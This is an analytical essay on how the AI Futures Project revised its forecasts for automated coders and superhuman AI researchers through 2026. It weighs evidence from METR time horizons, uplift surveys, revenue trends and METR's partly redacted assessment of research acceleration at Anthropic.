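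The forecasts concern several milestones. The superhuman AI researcher comes after the automated coder and is good enough that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. The last milestone is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date | Central forecasts | Change of model | New data | Change of judgment |
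|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder: December 2028 in the model, 2030 for Lifland | First version | | Lifland allowed for unknown errors in the model |
| December 2025 | Automated coder: late 2029 for Kokotajlo, early 2032 for Lifland | New model and a somewhat weaker milestone | | Less speed-up expected before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 for Kokotajlo, mid-2030 for Lifland | | METR's revised tasks and three newer models | Shorter doubling times; a lower threshold for Kokotajlo |
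| August 2026 | Automated coder: slightly earlier; Halstead gives 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035 | Uplift and revenue methods added; no deliberate slowdown assumed | Staff surveys and company revenue | Kokotajlo a little surer than the model, Halstead less sure |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: probably 2027; TED-AI: 35–65% before 2028 | Model runs filtered to match METR's estimate; simpler methods added | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Each author weighed the methods separately |

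The AI Futures Project credits the December model to Kokotajlo, Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner. Lifland's forecast date moved two years later even though the new milestone was slightly easier.

In the April revision, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That model's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, 12.3 doublings short of three working years. With a constant doubling time, the faster trend shortens the wait from 68 months to 49, and the lower threshold shortens it further to 43. About three-quarters of the change therefore comes from data on the trend and a quarter from his judgement about one model. These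 proportions are approximate because the actual forecasting model lets later doublings take less time.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were slightly more than two years apart in December and two years apart in April. But the wait Lifland forecast was about one and a half times as long as Kokotajlo's in December and nearly twice as long in April, so the same evidence changed both forecasts without bringing them closer in relative terms.

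### Why the group turned to uplift

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave two reasons for not relying on the time horizon alone. It was unclear what horizon, if any finite one, would correspond to an automated coder. People also disagreed strongly about whether later doublings of the horizon would take less time than earlier ones, and the answer could greatly change the forecast.

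Uplift reduces both problems. In the group's simple model, which extrapolates the growth of uplift minus one, Kokotajlo's estimates give a wait of 21 months. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds about three and a half months to the wait, and a threshold of 100 would bring it to 33 months. The group thinks the trend will bend upward somewhat as AI automates more kinds of coding, but expects this to matter less than it does for time horizons.

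The main disadvantage of uplift is that researchers can't measure it as directly as a time horizon. METR can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. To measure uplift, a researcher has to know how long the same people would have taken without AI.

### What studies of uplift have found

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure the speed-up. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

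METR's February 2026 progress report described newer data that pointed to an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Randomised trials require participants to do some tasks without AI, which deters the people who gain most from it. This problem gets worse as AI improves, so randomised trials, the best method for measuring uplift, become less reliable as their results become more interesting.

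Surveys don't require anyone to stop using AI, but they measure what people believe. METR (2026) asked respondents by what factor AI had changed the value of their work. The median answer was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5 for March 2027. The median answer for speed was 3. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

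Between the first two dates, uplift minus one rose from 0.3 to 1, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. If that rate continued, uplift in March 2027 would be 4.3 rather than the 2.5 that respondents forecast. Their forecast implies a doubling time of 20 months, so they either expect a sharp slowdown or don't think about their productivity as an exponential trend. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects this is because they remembered the earlier gap between what developers believed and what the trial found.

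Anthropic's staff surveys show much faster growth. The average estimate of coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months to April 2026, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The second survey came after staff had started using Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo corrected for this and got a doubling time of about three and a half months. He settled on five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

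Employees may exaggerate their uplift. If they overstate uplift minus one by the same factor in every survey, the doubling time is still correct, just as it is when every time horizon is wrong by the same factor. If the exaggeration grows between surveys, the measured doubling time is too short. For example, if the reported uplift of 1.25 was accurate but the reported 4 was really only 2, uplift minus one doubled every three and a half months, even before any correction for Mythos. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey provided little evidence about overall risk, and criticised its sample size and the framing of its questions.

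Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to avoid self-reports by using a measure of output, Anthropic's announcement that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. In one such model, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of code's share in research. With a share of one-third, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. But the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, output rises 1.6-fold. Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

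OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would accept losing 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that this corresponds to each researcher working about 1.3 times as fast. The comparison is with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so total uplift should be somewhat higher. By contrast, an informal Slack poll at Anthropic in October 2026 put uplift at 12.

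These results cover coding, research and work in general, so they shouldn't all agree. Putting each one into the group's simple model still shows how much the predicted wait depends on which result is used. The table assumes a doubling time of five months and counts the wait to reach a threshold of 20 from the date of each estimate.

| Evidence | Uplift | Wait for an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
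| METR's first trial, early 2025 | 0.84 | No date, because there is no gain to extrapolate |
| METR's newer developer data | 1.04 to 1.2 | 44 to 33 months |
| OpenAI researchers' trade-offs | 1.3 | 30 months |
| METR's survey, value of work | 2 | 21 months |
| METR's survey, speed of work | 3 | 16 months |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | 13 months |
| Anthropic's Slack poll, October 2026 | 12 | 4 months |

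The threshold, which was so uncertain for time horizons, now matters little, but the present level of uplift is uncertain instead. The forecast is still easier to narrow this way, because researchers can study present uplift, while nobody can observe the time horizon of an automated coder until one exists.

### When three methods give one date

The August update used a third method, based on company revenue. The group fitted a curve relating AI capability to the annual revenue of the leading AI developer, and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected growth to slow and assumed a five- to sevenfold increase each year.

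The revenue threshold is a guess, and if revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by 15 months. The growth rate has also been rising. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company grew faster.

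Kokotajlo was struck that his estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave almost the same date for the automated coder. He had guessed the inputs without first working out what dates they would give, so he took the agreement as some reason to be more confident. The update reports that its authors were "somewhat more confident" overall because both their evidence and their modelling had improved.

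The agreement deserves more confidence if the methods could be wrong in different ways. If each of the three methods has a standard error of one year and their errors are independent, their average has a standard error of seven months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the average is nearly 11 months, so the second and third methods add very little.

A high correlation is likely because each method estimates the effective compute that an automated coder would need, and the model then applies the same forecast of effective compute growth. The same person also chose the inputs for all three methods. Coding agents have increased both uplift and revenue, and much of the data on both comes from Anthropic. Choosing the inputs involves a lot of judgement, as Kokotajlo's change of threshold in April shows. Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before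 choosing his own inputs for that method.

Kokotajlo's fourth check compared the pace of real events with the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. But the quantities behind this average varied widely. By the group's own estimate, revenue was at 80% of the predicted level and uplift at only 17%. A forecaster who considered uplift the best measure had less reason to be reassured by the overall score.

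With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the chance of arrival after 2034. He did so because the model's input data were rough and he wanted to allow for problems that nobody had thought of. He also saw reasons to expect earlier dates. An early test by P-Zero Research had found that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at choosing promising research directions, at least on tasks with checkable answers, and he expected more spending on AI than the model assumed.

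Lifland also moved the model's dates later, but by less than he had in 2025, when he moved December 2028 to 2030. He thought that earlier adjustment had been right. If the November forecast is correct, the model's original date of December 2028 will have been more accurate than his 2030.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic provided free AI for the analysis but did not pay METR.

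METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

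That interval leaves out uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for why 1.4 is lower than 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent progress look too fast, which would be a reason to trust the 1.4 more. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so that comparing Anthropic with them understates its progress, which would be a reason to trust the 1.9 more.

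The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone would fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. Including the internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from an earlier 1.7 to 1.9.

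METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the present acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. He adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far it applies to messier work.

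Making each researcher faster speeds up overall progress by a much smaller factor, because research also needs computing power and AI doesn't automatically supply more of it. Tadepalli first calculated that researchers would have to work seven times as fast for AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.6. He then decided this couldn't be right, because if researchers worked seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its research staff, or 91% of the computing power it uses for experiments, to losing its best AI.

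He suggests that the missing cause is experimental compute. METR ruled out training compute but not experimental compute, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. The uplift implied by OpenAI's survey contributes a further factor of 1.10 to 1.12. Multiplying the two gives about 1.4, which is well below 1.9 but matches METR's figure for all developers.

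This doesn't settle the cause, because Tadepalli has no direct measurement of Anthropic's experimental compute and thinks AI's true contribution was somewhat above what the OpenAI survey implies. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If better AI causes most of the acceleration, each new model should speed up work on the next, but if more computing power does, the acceleration should weaken when Anthropic can no longer expand its supply of compute so quickly.

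### The November forecasts

Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's report to mean that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The added 0.7 is about 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's central estimate. That speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, whereas in August the group had judged the speed-up to be well behind it.

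In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. He and all his co-authors now thought one would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They named METR's report as the largest single reason. They used several methods to estimate the date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
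| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how many research tasks AI can automate | Late 2027 |
| Extending researchers' self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

When the update came out on 10 November 2026, the earliest date was about three months away and the latest about 20 months away, so the dates agree less than they seem to. Most of the methods also depend on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of that data, so they are no more independent than the three methods used in August.

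The full model simulates many futures, each with different assumptions about how AI improves. To get the earliest date, the authors kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026, then looked at when those reached a superhuman researcher. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because in the simulations that matched only the November figure, the speed-up had typically grown faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November.

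By the forecasters' own account, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Filtering treats METR's estimate as exact, but a forecaster who started at 4% shouldn't go straight to certainty. If she thinks METR would be five times more likely to report such a figure if it were true than if it were false, her probability rises to 17%. To reach even odds, she would have to think it 24 times more likely, which is hard to justify when METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3.

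However, the 4% is the model's own estimate, and the group that built it had never fully trusted the model. An unexpected result is also evidence that the model was wrong. If a rival model had given the same result a 40% chance, METR's report would favour the rival by ten to one. The group looked for the mistake but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. Its earliest date therefore comes from a model that had just failed for reasons nobody fully understands, so the simpler extrapolations matter more.

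The new forecasts are much earlier than the old ones, but not more certain on every question. The new probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 are between 35% and 65%, close to 50%, where a yes/no forecast is most uncertain. In April, Lifland's median for the much easier automated coder was mid-2030, so he almost certainly gave TED-AI before 2028 a far lower chance then. If so, his uncertainty about that question, measured by p(1 − p), went up.

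METR's report seems to have brought the group's forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher closer together. People outside the group interpreted the same evidence differently. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were starting to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation, and thought others were making revisions they should have made months earlier.

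Tadepalli also makes a more basic objection. People who expect transformative AI much later often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that this will quickly produce expert-level ability in everything else, because AI companies may need slow-to-collect data from other fields. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report gives these people little reason to change their minds about how quickly the other abilities will follow. The AI Futures Model assumes that gaining those abilities is largely more of the same research, so evidence about automating AI research can change its whole forecast.

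He adds that Google DeepMind's recent models caught up with those of its rivals, even though its own data on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. That would be surprising if AI uplift were the main thing separating the leading companies. But the gap between their unreleased models may still be large, and outsiders can't check whether it is.

### When the best evidence is private

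Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that publishing confidential details could help other companies move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it listed the important types of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

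Everyone else has to rely on METR's conclusion because they can't see the redacted evidence. Suppose a reader thinks METR would reach that conclusion 80% of the time if AI were doubling the pace of progress, and 20% of the time if it weren't. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 4 for that reader. Someone who saw the underlying data might have found a ratio of 20, or only 1.5, but the reader can't tell which and has to use 4.

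A second reader who trusts METR less may use a ratio of 2. If both readers started from the same forecast, they will disagree after reading the report, and discussing the public evidence won't resolve their disagreement. Neither reader can tell whether the redacted data are independent of the benchmark scores in the public version. If METR's judgement already takes those scores into account, counting them again would make the forecast too narrow.

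Anthropic's August risk report shows that private evidence can also make a public statement misleading. The company wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic said there that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report.

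A speed-up slightly above 2 rather than slightly below it hardly changes a forecast, but it can cross a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, judged from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

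A public forecaster who read only the August report had to guess whether "not yet by a factor of 2" meant 1.2 or 1.97. In the group's simple model, where the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, going from 1.2 to 1.97 takes 11 months. The forecaster would have learned more about the present pace from the private number than from most of the public evidence on uplift.

Publishing everything might not produce agreement, though. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain about how to combine it.
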